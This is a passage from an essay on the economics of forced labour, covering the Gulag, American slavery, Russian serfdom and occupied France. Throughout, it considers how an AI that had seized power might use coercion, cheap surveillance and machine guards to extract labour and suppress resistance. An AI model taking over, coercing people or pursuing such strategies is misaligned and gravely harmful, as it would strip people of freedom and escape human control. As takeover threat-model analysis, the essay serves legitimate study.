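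Fenoaltea's theory predicts that masters will rely on pain for gangs doing heavy work and on rewards for people doing careful work. The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit this pattern. Forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. The Chocó gold mines in Colombia look like an exception, because many of the slaves there gained their freedom. Fenoaltea replies that these miners washed gold out of gravel, which is careful work. That is plausible, but the theory is harder to prove wrong if its defenders can reclassify a mine after the fact.

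### Paying for what a master could not see

Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and information*, explains masters' use of rewards by what they could observe. Some slaves knew far more about their work than their masters did, which economists call asymmetric information. For example, a master in Rome couldn't tell whether his agent in a distant port had been lazy or had found no buyers.

An example shows why such a master might pay. Suppose an enslaved trader can bring in only 40 on a bad day. On a good day, he can bring in 100 if he makes an extra effort and 40 if he doesn't. Half the days are good, but the master sees only the takings.

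| Master's policy | Master gets on a good day | Master gets on a bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 100 and punish any shortfall | 100 | 40, and punishes the trader for bad luck | 70, less the harm done by punishing |
| Demand 40 and give the trader a third of anything above it | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Send someone to watch the market | 100 | 40 | 70, less the cost of watching |

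If a third of the extra money is enough to make the trader take the trouble, sharing is better for the master than sending a watcher who costs more than 10 a day. It is also better than punishing if each punishment costs the master more than 20 in injuries, sabotage or escape attempts. The trader gets his 20 only because the master can't tell whether the day was good or bad. If watching became free, the master could demand 100 on good days and 40 on bad ones, and the trader would lose his share.

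Dari-Mattiacci's model predicts that masters will reward slaves whose work is hard to observe, and will free those who do it well. Evidence from Rome and the Atlantic world supports this, since slaves in such jobs were more likely to gain freedom. But the pattern could have other causes. Barzel quotes a historian of the West Indies who notes that domestic servants and craftsmen knew their masters personally and had more chances to earn cash. Both would have helped them gain freedom even if their masters could have watched them perfectly.

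### Rewards in an Arctic labour camp

Few employers have had as much power over their workers as the Soviet secret police had at Norilsk, an Arctic camp in the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. From 1935 Norilsk's prisoners built and ran a huge nickel works, and their number peaked at about 92,000 in 1951. They had almost nowhere to escape to. In 1942 those in production and construction worked an average of 349 days.

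*Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes the many punishments and rewards available to administrators under the rules of 1939. Administrators could isolate prisoners for up to twenty days, stop their letters for six months, cut their food or bring criminal charges against those who kept refusing to work. They could also reward good workers with better food, boots, a separate dining room, a place on a roll of honour and the best seats in the camp theatre.

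Food was the most powerful of these because prisoners had so little of it, but it was also risky to use. A prisoner who missed the work target, or norm, got less to eat, became weaker and was then likely to miss it again. This often led to disease, and the camp lost a worker. In 1937, Norilsk's managers found that cash bonuses were too expensive, so they took 400 grams of bread from the basic ration and gave it back as "bonus bread". This was a threat to take away food, judged by what prisoners could otherwise have expected, though administrators called it a reward.

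The cash bonuses were small, averaging about two roubles or less per prisoner per working day from 1936 to 1949. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer, A. A. Gayevsky, proposed an improvement worth 185,100 roubles to the plant. He received 100 roubles, a note in his file and the right to eat engineers' meals, which he seems to have valued more than the money.

### Buying work with freedom

Administrators could also offer a shorter sentence, which no ordinary employer can. Under the system of workday credits, meeting or exceeding the norm took extra days off a prisoner's remaining time. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz 2003) reproduces the main scale used from 1948. The last column of the table below shows a prisoner's total output before release, where 100 is the output of a prisoner who just met the norm and served the full sentence without credits.

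| Output needed, as a share of the norm | Days credited per day worked | Share of sentence left to serve | Output before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 67% | 67 |
| 111% | 0.75 | 57% | 63 |
| 121% | 1 | 50% | 61 |
| 136% | 1.5 | 40% | 54 |
| 151% | 2 | 33% | 50 |

The hardest workers produced the least in total because they left so early. Output rose as soon as the scheme began, while the loss of prisoners came later, but Ertz calculates that this delay could justify the scheme only to administrators who cared very little about the future. With ten-year sentences and one day's credit for 20% more output, they would have had to discount future output by more than 50% a year.

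Ertz thinks they were trying to improve the camps' finances instead. A prisoner cost about the same to feed and guard however much he produced. Suppose he cost 95 a year and produced 100, leaving a surplus of 5 a year, or 50 over ten years. If he produced 121 a year and left after five years, the camp would gain 26 a year, or 130 in all. Total output would fall from 1,000 to 605, but the surplus would more than double.

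This explanation is an inference from how the scheme worked, and the government did not always make the same choice. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, had abolished an earlier version of the credits in 1939. Officials expected to be more than 130,000 prisoners short that spring, and Beria hoped harsher punishment and better food for good workers could replace early release. Soon after the war, officials complained that the remaining incentives were "utterly insufficient". They brought credits back in stages, beginning with projects of special importance.

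At some construction sites, the share of prisoners who produced more than 125% of the norm then roughly doubled, to over half. One Gulag manager reported that prisoners who had hidden their qualifications to get easy indoor jobs were now asking for work that used them. Guards could not find these skills by watching, but the prisoners revealed them when they had something to gain.

Credits reached Norilsk in May 1950. Three weeks later, its managers asked for easier terms because they thought the norms too hard to exceed in the Arctic. The best mining teams could reach only about 130%, and the plant had never produced more than 4% above its nickel target. The camp's director, V. S. Zverev, didn't wait for approval before giving the top credit of two days at 121% of the norm in one branch and 136% in another. Ertz's account and his earlier one with Borodkin differ on which branch was mining.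 The easier terms then cut Norilsk's supply of skilled workers. According to a 1953 report, the most skilled prisoners had left during the previous two years, and 80% of the new arrivals had no qualifications.

### Wages for prisoners

In April 1950 the government also introduced wages in most camps. It based them on reduced civilian rates and deducted the cost of food and clothing. In 1952 the average Norilsk prisoner received about 225 roubles a month in cash, roughly 15% of what civilians earned in comparable jobs. Almost 5,000 prisoners got more than 500 roubles, while over 8,000 got less than 75.

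The Gulag's inspectors thought that wages worked. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG* that the share of prisoners who missed their norms in thirteen regions fell from 31.9% in the first quarter of 1951 to 20.9% in the second. Output per worker rose by 14.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from the end of winter. In the Vorkuta coal camps, output per worker rose by about 7% from the first half of 1950 to the second. Prisoners there also spent about five times as much on food in the camp shops, so wages may have made them stronger as well as more willing to work.

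Even with wages and credits, prisoners did worse than civilians. In 1951, 27.4% of prisoners in the Interior Ministry's enterprises missed their norms, compared with 10.9% of its civilian workers. Prisoners often had heavier jobs and poorer food, so coercion alone may not explain the gap.

Guarding accounted for 20–25% of the cost of keeping prisoners in the Gulag's last years, and management for about another 10%. Guarding cost more when prisoners worked in small groups. The interior minister, Sergei Kruglov, complained in a letter to the government that prisoners lent to other ministries cost much more than civilians because they worked in scattered groups that needed many guards.

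Norilsk reduced the need for guards by keeping people there after their release. In 1950 the plant had 25,000 "free" workers, but 15,000 of them were former prisoners and about 5,000 more were exiles or settlers whom the state had sent there. Many could not legally leave, and former prisoners did not get the extra pay that attracted volunteers to the Arctic. They would work for less because their alternatives were so poor.

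Norilsk was a high-priority camp with healthier prisoners than most. In 1942 and 1943 its death rate averaged 5.5% a year, compared with 25% across all the camps. Its managers therefore had more reason to invest in their workers than managers elsewhere. But credits and wages eventually spread through most of the Gulag.

### How prisoners faked their work

A controller who punishes people based on their output figures gives them a reason to falsify those figures. Gulag prisoners called this kind of faking *tufta* or *tukhta*. *Tukhta* (Welsh, 2023) retells the story of Victor Herman, an American prisoner in Siberia who had to fill a railway wagon with logs. Under the snow he found an old ramp made of logs. He sawed these up and stacked them crosswise with gaps between them to fill the wagon quickly. The guards didn't look closely enough to notice.

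The camps tried to save on supervision by making prisoners watch each other. They divided the prisoners into brigades and based each member's food on the whole brigade's output, so that each had a reason to drive the others on. But this also gave the members a reason to collude in lying about their output. Gustaw Herling, a writer and former prisoner, thought no brigade could beat its norm without cheating.

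Many of the people who checked the work were prisoners too. An official review in 1951 found that they often forged the records, sometimes because criminal gangs threatened them and sometimes by agreement. Camp managers may not have tried hard to stop this, since they earned bonuses for beating their targets. The fraud makes the reported gains from wages uncertain, because prisoners who could earn money for extra output had another reason to fake it.

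### How much guarding whole economies do

Free economies also employ many people to watch others. Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, count police, soldiers, private security guards and the supervisors who keep employees working. Their broadest measure adds the unemployed, on the theory that fear of unemployment keeps other people working hard. In the United States, the share of the labour force employed in guard labour rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

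How much of this is really guarding is debatable. Econlib points out that supervisors are the largest group in the count, and that the economist Douglass North thought they added value by helping production run smoothly. A foreman who trains new staff does quite different work from a camp guard. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?* notes that even the narrower count includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private security guards make up only about a third of it.

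Countries with similar totals can also differ widely. According to Phenomenal World's *Reserve Guards*, the United States had less than half as much unemployment as Spain or Greece but 50% more supervisory labour. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how much coercion an economy contains, but a more useful reminder that employers pay for supervision even when their workers are free to leave.

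### If watching became almost free

An AI might avoid most of these costs. It could watch every worker through cameras around the clock and compare each one's daily output with that of millions of others. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* lists many modern trends that work against slavery, including more complex jobs, more automation and greater vulnerability to sabotage. It finds only two that favour slavery, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape, and AI could strengthen both.

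The Gulag's accounts suggest how much this might matter. In 1952 the camps it ran directly planned to earn 5,054 million roubles and needed a subsidy of 507 million to cover their costs. If guards took 20–25% of those costs, free guarding would have turned the deficit into a surplus of roughly 600 to 900 million roubles, though it would not have made prisoners as productive as civilians.

Cheaper monitoring also lowers the cost of using threats more than the cost of using payments. A controller that can check everyone must still pay all those who obey, but it carries out a threat only against people it catches, rightly or wrongly. Better monitoring reduces wrongful punishments. Among 1,000 people who obey, a controller would punish 100 if its false-alarm rate were 10%, but only one if the rate were 0.1%.

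China provides some evidence on how governments use cheaper surveillance to prevent resistance. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has to spend money to keep everyone fairly content. Surveillance lets the ruler single out the opponents. Xu found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, but less spending on public goods. The government replaced some of its incentives with threats. It also needed more policing, because police still had to arrest the activists whom surveillance identified.

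The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, they looked at weather that usually brings more people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it can't show whether people became content or merely afraid.

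### When better monitoring improves pay

Better monitoring had a different effect on minibus drivers in Kenya. Drivers usually rent a minibus from its owner for a fixed sum each day and keep the rest of what they earn. The owner can't see how many passengers they carry or how roughly they drive, so a driver can claim to have had a bad day or damage the vehicle by taking short cuts over bad roads. In *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer fitted trackers to about 250 minibuses and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to the data.

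Those owners asked their drivers for a lower daily payment. The drivers worked longer and took better care of the vehicles, and the owners' profits rose. Both sides could gain because the owners no longer had to set a high daily payment to protect themselves against things they couldn't see.

The drivers' position resembles that of the enslaved trader, who would have lost his share if his master could have watched the market. The main difference is that the drivers could leave. An owner who used the tracker only to demand more from a driver might soon have had to find another driver. Better monitoring therefore tends to make pay for results more effective when people have good alternatives, and threats more effective when they don't.

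A controller also has to do something useful with what it sees. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined many studies of electronic monitoring at work and found no evidence that it improved performance on average, though it did increase stress. Employers are still adopting it. In a 2025 OECD survey of managers, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, 90% of American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40% in Japan. Many of the managers worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the software's decisions.

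Some places already combine cheap monitoring with forced labour. Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) describes compounds in Cambodia where gangs hold people captive and make them defraud strangers online. The compounds have cameras, fences and guards with electric batons, and survivors described beatings and torture. By Fenoaltea's reasoning, rewards should suit this work better than pain, because winning a stranger's trust takes skill and patience. Threats can still extract careful work when results are easy to measure, and here the work takes place on a screen and the gang can count the money each person brings in. Even so, some gangs in the region also pay commission.

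### What a camera would still miss

A camera on the outside of Victor Herman's wagon would have shown a full load. An AI with more cameras, or a set of scales, would probably have caught him, and prisoners couldn't have threatened or bribed it as they did the camp's clerks. Hidden abilities are much harder to detect, because the prisoners who hid their qualifications looked just like people who had none.

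An AI could try to solve this by judging results. It might be able to check an engineer's design that it couldn't have produced, because checking is often easier than inventing. But an AI that could tell whether an engineer was idle or facing an impossible problem could often do the work itself. Easy monitoring would therefore help the AI least when it lacked the workers' expertise, and most when it knew exactly what to do and needed only physical labor, as with workers who follow instructions through an earpiece.

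Forced work may be worth very little. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* points out that if workers produce only 0.1% more than it costs to keep them, monitoring that costs another 0.1% wipes out the profit. If their work were worth less than their food, keeping them would lose money even if monitoring were free.

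## What forced labour produces and who gains from it

Many of the people who used forced labour made money from it, even after paying for overseers and guards. American slave owners were among the richest people in the country in 1860. Whether an AI would use forced labour depends partly on how much that labour produces, and partly on who bears the costs and who gains.

### How threats reduce the wage

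*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can use both threats and pay. The employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing worse for the worker, including guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer. The employer then offers a contract that sets one wage or punishment for success and another for failure. A worker who refuses gets their best alternative, minus the harm the guns do before the worker escapes. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely. The employer can't see effort, so the contract can depend only on whether the job succeeded.

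The employer does best by paying the worker after a success and punishing them after a failure. The gap between those two outcomes motivates the worker. Coercion makes refusal worse, which lets the employer lower both outcomes without widening the gap. For the same effort, each extra unit of coercion cuts the wage after success by one unit and makes the punishment after failure one unit harsher.

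Coercion saves the employer money only when the worker succeeds, since there is no wage to cut after a failure. One unit of coercion saves an average of 0.5 in pay if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if the worker succeeds 90% of the time. Because harder work makes success more likely, coercion is worth more to an employer who wants hard work, and it also makes that work cheaper to obtain.

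Suppose the first unit of coercion costs the employer 0.1, the second 0.2, the third 0.3 and so on. The employer keeps adding units until the next one would cost more than it saves. The table compares the result with getting the same effort without coercion.

| Chance of success | Units of coercion | Saved in pay | Cost of coercion | Employer's gain | Worker's loss | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
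| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5 | −4.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 9 | −5.4 |

The worker loses more than the employer saves because harsher punishments hurt the worker without earning the employer anything. In the first row, the worker loses 2.5 in pay and 2.5 in punishment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model coercion always increases effort and reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. If coercion is cheap enough, it makes people work past the point where the extra output is worth the strain.

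An employer who could see effort directly could dictate it and would never need to punish anyone who obeyed. Each unit of coercion would then save a full unit of pay. With the costs above, the employer would use 10 units of coercion and the worker would lose 10. Perfect monitoring, which an AI might come close to, would therefore end the wasted punishments but leave the worker worse off than in either row of the table.

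### Outside options and hidden skills

In the model, an employer buys fewer guns when workers have a better outside option. If a nearby city starts to offer workers 1 more, the employer has to pay them 1 more after each success. Hard work becomes more expensive, so the employer asks for less of it, and with fewer successes coercion saves less money. The worker gains the extra 1 and also faces less coercion.

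In the model, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, because a more productive one wants more effort and uses more force to get it. A market in slaves therefore makes slaves worse off, because the most productive owners outbid the others.

The British West Indies offer some evidence on outside options. After slavery ended there in 1838, former owners used the law to keep workers on their plantations, according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of research by Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler. VoxEU reports that sugar exports fell sharply on islands where freed people had alternatives to plantation work. Plantations continued to prosper on Antigua and Barbados, where geography left freed people few alternatives. This fits the model, although exports are only an indirect sign of how planters treated their workers.

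In the model, coerced workers also avoid learning skills that are useful only to their employer, because employers coerce more productive workers more. Workers may even gain by sabotaging equipment. Skills that are useful elsewhere help them in two ways, by improving their outside option and by reducing coercion. Employers therefore prefer to teach skills that are worth little elsewhere.

Forced labour is rare in work that needs care. Fenoaltea attributed this to the psychology of fear, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another possible explanation. If careful work depends on skills that people must choose to acquire, coercion discourages them from acquiring those skills. An AI that needed engineers to keep learning would face this problem even if it could watch them all day.

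### Whether scarce labour means more coercion

Economists and historians have long disagreed about how a shortage of workers affects coercion. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarcity encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers can demand high wages and employers have more to gain by forcing them to work. Caribbean history seems to support his argument, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed.

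Western Europe seems to show the reverse. The Black Death killed at least a third of its people in the fourteenth century, and many historians argue that the survivors could find better terms elsewhere, which helped to end serfdom. In 1976 Robert Brenner objected that populations had also fallen in Eastern Europe, where lords made serfdom harsher.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labour scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. Scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it can also improve workers' outside options, which discourages it. The result depends on which rises more. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 and could get 40 elsewhere, a gap of 60. If scarcity raises these figures to 110 and 60, the gap shrinks to 50 and coercion falls. If it raises them to 130 and 45, the gap grows to 85 and coercion increases.

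Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the first case resembles Western Europe, where serfs could run away to towns. In Eastern Europe, towns were fewer and weaker, and Western buyers were pushing up the price of grain. This could plausibly settle the dispute, but they don't test it with data from the period. They do cite a study of nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could have workers prosecuted for breaking their contracts. The study found evidence that higher demand for labour leads to more coercion.

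Scarcity can also discourage coercion when an employer must pay for guards before knowing how many workers there will be, because the spending is more likely to pay off where people are plentiful. Acemoglu and two other economists had earlier found that European colonisers were more likely to set up forced labour systems in densely populated places.

If an AI killed most people while it still needed workers, the survivors would be scarce and have nowhere to go. The model then predicts more coercion, as in Eastern Europe. Robots would reduce coercion if they made human output less valuable.

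### How productive American slavery was

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman started a long argument by claiming that Southern slave farms were more efficient than free ones. They attributed much of this efficiency to gang labour, in which teams of slaves worked at an intense pace. Their claim contradicted Adam Smith, who had argued that people who don't work for themselves have little reason to work well.

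Critics disputed both the explanation for the high output and the meaning of "efficient". Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode credited much of the output to better varieties of cotton. Fogel and Engerman had estimated that owners kept about 10% of what slaves produced, but Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch put the figure at 50%. Paul David and Peter Temin argued that comparisons of output and diet missed the main point, that slaves couldn't choose how to work or what to consume.

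According to Hornbeck and Logan's *One Giant Leap* (2025), economists now largely accept that slavery was profitable for owners. By upper-end estimates, enslaved people produced 50% more per person than they would have if free.

Events after the Civil War suggest why. Landowners who wanted to keep the gangs offered roughly two and a half times the usual pay, but most freed people refused. Black men worked 15–20% fewer hours than before and Black women 40–55% fewer, partly because the women could now look after their own homes and children. Farm output in the former slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. Ransom and Sutch attribute the fall mainly to people choosing to work less, though the war had also done great damage. Slavery's high output therefore depended on work that people would not do willingly, even for much better pay.

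Buying slaves could also be cheaper for an owner than hiring free workers. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) summarises an argument Suresh Naidu made in 2020. Free workers have their own preferences about employers, so an employer who wants more of them usually has to raise wages. Suppose ten people will work for $10 each, but an eleventh wants $11. If everyone gets the same wage, hiring the eleventh costs the employer $21, because the other ten each get another dollar. A slave owner could buy one more slave at the market price without that extra expense, and could send slaves wherever the crop was most valuable.

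### The costs that owners didn't pay

A slave owner compared what slaves produced with what it cost to buy and keep them. Hornbeck and Logan also count what the slaves themselves lost. They estimate that an enslaved person, averaged over adults and children, produced $60 a year in 1860. About $30 of this went on the person's food, clothing and housing, and the owner kept the rest. A free person in Southern farming earned about $40.

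The cost of being enslaved is much harder to estimate, so Hornbeck and Logan measure it in several ways. In each case, the gain from freeing someone is the cost they had borne minus the $60 they had produced.

| What the estimate counts | Cost per person per year | Gain per person freed | Total gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pay people wanted for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
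| That pay, plus payment for the rest of their time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The last row uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Hornbeck and Logan set it at $6,000, or 150 times a free person's income of $40, and convert this to $420 a year at 7% interest. Freeing someone then reduces output from $60 to $40 but reduces the cost of the work from $420 to $40, a net gain of $360.

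Hornbeck and Logan compare these gains to a 4% to 35% rise in the productivity of the whole US economy, or 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the time. They don't show up in GDP, which measures what people produce but not what they suffer or give up to produce it.

The estimates vary widely because they depend heavily on the value placed on freedom. Estimates based on small risks of death may be a poor guide to a lifetime of slavery, and Hornbeck and Logan accept that their figure may be too high or too low. If they value enslaved people's lives using the average American income instead of a farm worker's, the gain reaches 125% of GDP. The lowest estimate is easier to defend because it rests on terms that freed people actually turned down, and it leaves out violence and the separation of families.

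### The American economy without slavery

Allen and colleagues estimate what would have happened if the United States had ended slavery without a war. They used the 1860 census to work out where free and enslaved people lived and what work they did. Free people tended to avoid places with malaria, but owners sent enslaved people there, often to grow cotton.

Allen and colleagues base their estimate of what enslaved workers received on army forts, which hired free workers and rented slaves for the same jobs. The forts paid slave owners about 18% less than they paid free workers. Allen and colleagues take the difference to be the cost of feeding and housing the slaves, which would mean that slaves received about 18% of the value of their work. For the whole country, they estimate that an enslaved worker received $61 a year and earned the owner a profit of $276. These figures are higher than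 Hornbeck and Logan's partly because they leave out children and old people.

Allen and colleagues then remove slavery from their model one part at a time. For each set of changes, the table shows the pay rise that would have been worth as much to an enslaved worker.

| What changes | Equivalent rise in pay | Change in US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose how hard to work | 361% | −0.9% |
| They also keep everything they earn | 731% | +6.5% |
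| They also choose their job and home within the South | 889% | −2.9% |
| They can also move to the North | 1,192% | +9.1% |

Output falls in the third row because people leave productive but unhealthy cotton land. It rises in the last row because more than two thirds of those freed move to the more productive North. Free workers lose slightly from the extra competition, and slave owners lose all their profit from slavery. With about 1.9 million enslaved people of working age, that profit comes to more than $500 million a year.

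The 9.1% gain is less certain than the loss to owners because the model assumes that the economy would have worked efficiently without slavery and that freed people could have moved as easily as anyone else. But freed people faced violence and restrictive laws, and Allen and colleagues find signs that these kept many from moving. Hornbeck and Logan estimate a large gain without assuming any rise in output, so the case that slavery was wasteful doesn't depend on the 9.1% figure.

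### Russia after serfdom

Output rose after Russia freed its serfs in 1861. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compares provinces where serfs made up different shares of the rural population, from 0.1% in Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev. If serfdom had held farming back, harvests should have improved most after 1861 in the provinces with the largest shares of serfs.

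Provinces with many serfs might have differed in other ways, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya allowed each province its own long-term trend. They also used Catherine the Great's eighteenth-century takeover of the church's lands and the serfs on them, which left some provinces with fewer serfs for reasons unrelated to later harvests.

In an average province, abolishing serfdom raised the grain harvested per seed by 16.5%, equal to 39 years of ordinary progress. Industrial output rose by 48%. Army recruits from former serf families were 1.35 centimetres taller if born after emancipation, which suggests they had eaten better as children.

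The gain in harvests came from personal freedom. A later land reform reduced that gain by giving land to village communes. Many communes regularly redistributed plots among households, so families had little reason to improve a plot they might soon lose.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya think freedom helped mainly because it stopped lords from raising their demands after a good harvest. Suppose a village harvests 100 and owes its lord 40. The villagers work harder and harvest 120, so they keep an extra 20. The lord sees that they can produce more and demands 60 from then on. They must work harder every year to keep the 60 they had before. Villagers who expect this will hold back from the start, which economists call the ratchet effect.

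The ratchet can hurt the lord too. Both sides would be better off if the villagers harvested 120 and the lord took 50, but the villagers won't do the extra work unless they believe he will stick to 50. Emancipation solved the problem by fixing what former serfs owed. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that harvests improved only in provinces where lords had been unable to make believable long-term promises, which is good evidence for this explanation.

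Some historians argue that serfdom was less harmful, because landlords could bring in new technology and feed peasants during famines. Russia also stayed poor for decades after it abolished serfdom in 1861. Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that Russia would have been about 50% richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, but that figure depends on strong assumptions about how long the gains would have kept growing.

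Differences in supervision may help explain why output fell in the American South but rose in Russia. American planters could watch a gang in a field and force it to keep up the pace. Russian lords often couldn't tell how hard serfs worked or how much they produced. The two countries differed in many other ways, including the damage from the Civil War, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the evidence that coercion gets more out of people when the coercer can see what they are doing.

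### Extraction from occupied France

Plantations and estates were mostly farms, whereas an AI would be taking over an industrial economy. Germany's occupation of France from 1940 to 1944 shows how much a conqueror can take from such an economy. Germany at first charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the troops cost. It also set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for German buyers. The payments came to roughly a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943.

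Germany needed relatively few of its own people to collect this money. French officials raised the taxes and French police did much of the policing. Most workers kept working in their usual jobs for wages, although those wages bought less and less. Germany threatened the French government, which took the money from the population.

Forcing individuals to work went less well. From 1942 Germany demanded French workers for its own factories, and in 1943 the French government began to conscript young men to meet this demand. More than 600,000 workers went, but many others hid, and some of them joined the Resistance. In September 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed to exempt many French factories producing for Germany, because their workers were more useful to him in France.

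The French economy shrank by about 40% between 1938 and 1943, partly because it was short of coal and raw materials. Germany took a growing share of this shrinking economy and still gained a great deal. The political scientist Peter Liberman used the German occupation of France and other cases to argue in 1996 that ruthless conquerors can profit from industrial countries. France is strong evidence that this is possible for a few years, but weaker evidence about a ruler who wants to keep an economy going for decades, because Germany was fighting for survival and had little reason to protect future French output.

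### Why waste may not stop a coercer

Forced labour can be wasteful for society and still profit the person who imposes it, so an intelligent AI that recognised the waste might still use it instead of paying people. In Hornbeck and Logan's baseline estimate, slavery cost each enslaved person $420 a year. The owner kept $30 of this, another $30 went back to the enslaved person as food and other goods, and the remaining $360 was lost. An AI that didn't care about people would have no more reason than the owner to take that loss into account.

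Paying people to do the same work would not have been profitable. Allen and colleagues estimate that an enslaved worker produced about $337 a year, of which the worker received $61 and the owner $276. Getting the same person to agree to the same work in the same place would have cost $788, so an employer would have lost $451 a year on each worker. Without coercion, much of this work would not have happened.

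Someone whose freedom was worth $420 a year to them could not afford to buy it, even from an owner who made only $30 a year from their labour. A freed person earned only about $40 a year and needed $30 of that to live as before. The remaining $10 was too little to make up for the owner's lost profit. Hornbeck and Logan add that the law restricted such purchases and that slaves could rarely borrow. People living under an AI that had already taken over might also be unable to bargain for their freedom, however much they valued it, because the AI could already control most of what they had to offer.

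A more capable coercer might also waste less without treating people any better. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that slavery would have been efficient by their measure if owners could have extracted enough for an average slave to sell for $5,600, compared with the roughly $430 their figures imply. The enslaved person would still have borne the full $420 cost.

Waste might deter an AI from using forced labour only if it reduces the AI's own income. Russian lords lost grain because serfs didn't trust their promises, and coerced experts may hide skills that an AI needs. An AI that ran the whole economy would also notice some losses that individual slave owners ignored. For example, it would gain by moving people from cotton fields to more productive work in the North, where slave owners could not legally take them. But it could order people to move without freeing them. Allen and colleagues find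 that owners had more trouble coercing people in manufacturing than in farming, so the AI would have more reason to offer incentives if the new jobs were in factories.

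## Which kinds of rule last

An AI that had already taken control would have to prevent resistance for as long as people were capable of it. Coercion can do this for centuries. Romans kept slaves for nearly a thousand years. After defeating a huge revolt led by Spartacus in 71 BC, they crucified 6,000 of the survivors, and slavery continued for centuries. Russian law tied serfs fully to the land in 1649, and serfdom lasted until 1861. In the United States, slavery was still profitable in 1860, and buyers were paying near-record prices for slaves, evidently expecting slavery to continue. It took a war to end it. Haiti is the only country where a slave revolt ended slavery for good.

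Systems of slavery didn't depend on any one ruler. Thousands of owners had a stake in them, and the courts, the army and most free people backed the owners. Roman slavery outlasted dozens of emperors, many of whom were killed by their own soldiers. An AI that wanted to keep control for itself would have to hold on to power as an emperor does, which has usually been harder than keeping control of slaves.

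### The strikes in the Soviet camps

The Gulag shows how a coercive system can falter when its enforcers hesitate. Armed revolts there had failed. According to *Truth Behind Bars*, a history centred on the Vorkuta coal camps, prisoners killed the guards at four small camps in 1947 and marched on the main complex. The authorities were waiting with aircraft and machine guns, and few of the prisoners survived.

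Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks the government released about 1.2 million prisoners, but the amnesty left out most political prisoners, many of whom were serving 25-year sentences. Then Stalin's colleagues arrested Beria, the head of the secret police, and camp officials no longer knew whose orders would count in a month. News of a workers' uprising in East Berlin also reached the camps.

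Starting in May, about 20,000 prisoners stopped work at Norilsk. The strike at Vorkuta began in July, and estimates of its size range from just over 10,000 to 30,000 people. The authorities had long encouraged Russians and Ukrainians to blame each other for their misery, so the organisers made sure every nationality had its own leaders. This removed the advantage a dictator has when he can threaten people one at a time.

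The strikers kept the bakery and the hospital running and even washed the guards' laundry. Several guards promised never to fire on them, and sympathetic soldiers carried messages between camps that the army had surrounded. But by the end of July, the government had found troops who would obey. On 1 August they fired into a crowd of prisoners who had linked arms at the gate of one camp. A surgeon counted 64 killed on the spot, while one prisoner put the dead at 400 or more.

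Moscow also offered concessions, including more letters, family visits, better food and higher pay. The strikers rejected them and held out until the authorities arrested their leaders or supplies ran low. In 1954 prisoners at Kengir, in Kazakhstan, ran their own camp for forty days before the army sent in tanks.

All these strikes ended in defeat, yet within a few years the government had freed most political prisoners and closed many camps. *Truth Behind Bars* credits the strikes with speeding this up. They probably did, but the first amnesty came before the first big strike of 1953, and many camps were already losing money. The strikes are better evidence of what gave prisoners leverage. Leningrad's factories burned Vorkuta's coal, and students there noticed the shortage at once. The guards' hesitation also gave the strikers time to organise. The prisoners would have had neither advantage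 against an AI that mined its own coal and used machines as guards.

### What bombing did in Vietnam

It is hard to measure whether force reduces resistance, because governments use the most force where resistance is already strong. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoids this problem by using rounded scores from an American computer program. During the Vietnam War, the program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, but printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was almost as secure as one that scored 2.51, but it appeared as a 2 instead of a 3, so the air force was more likely to bomb it.

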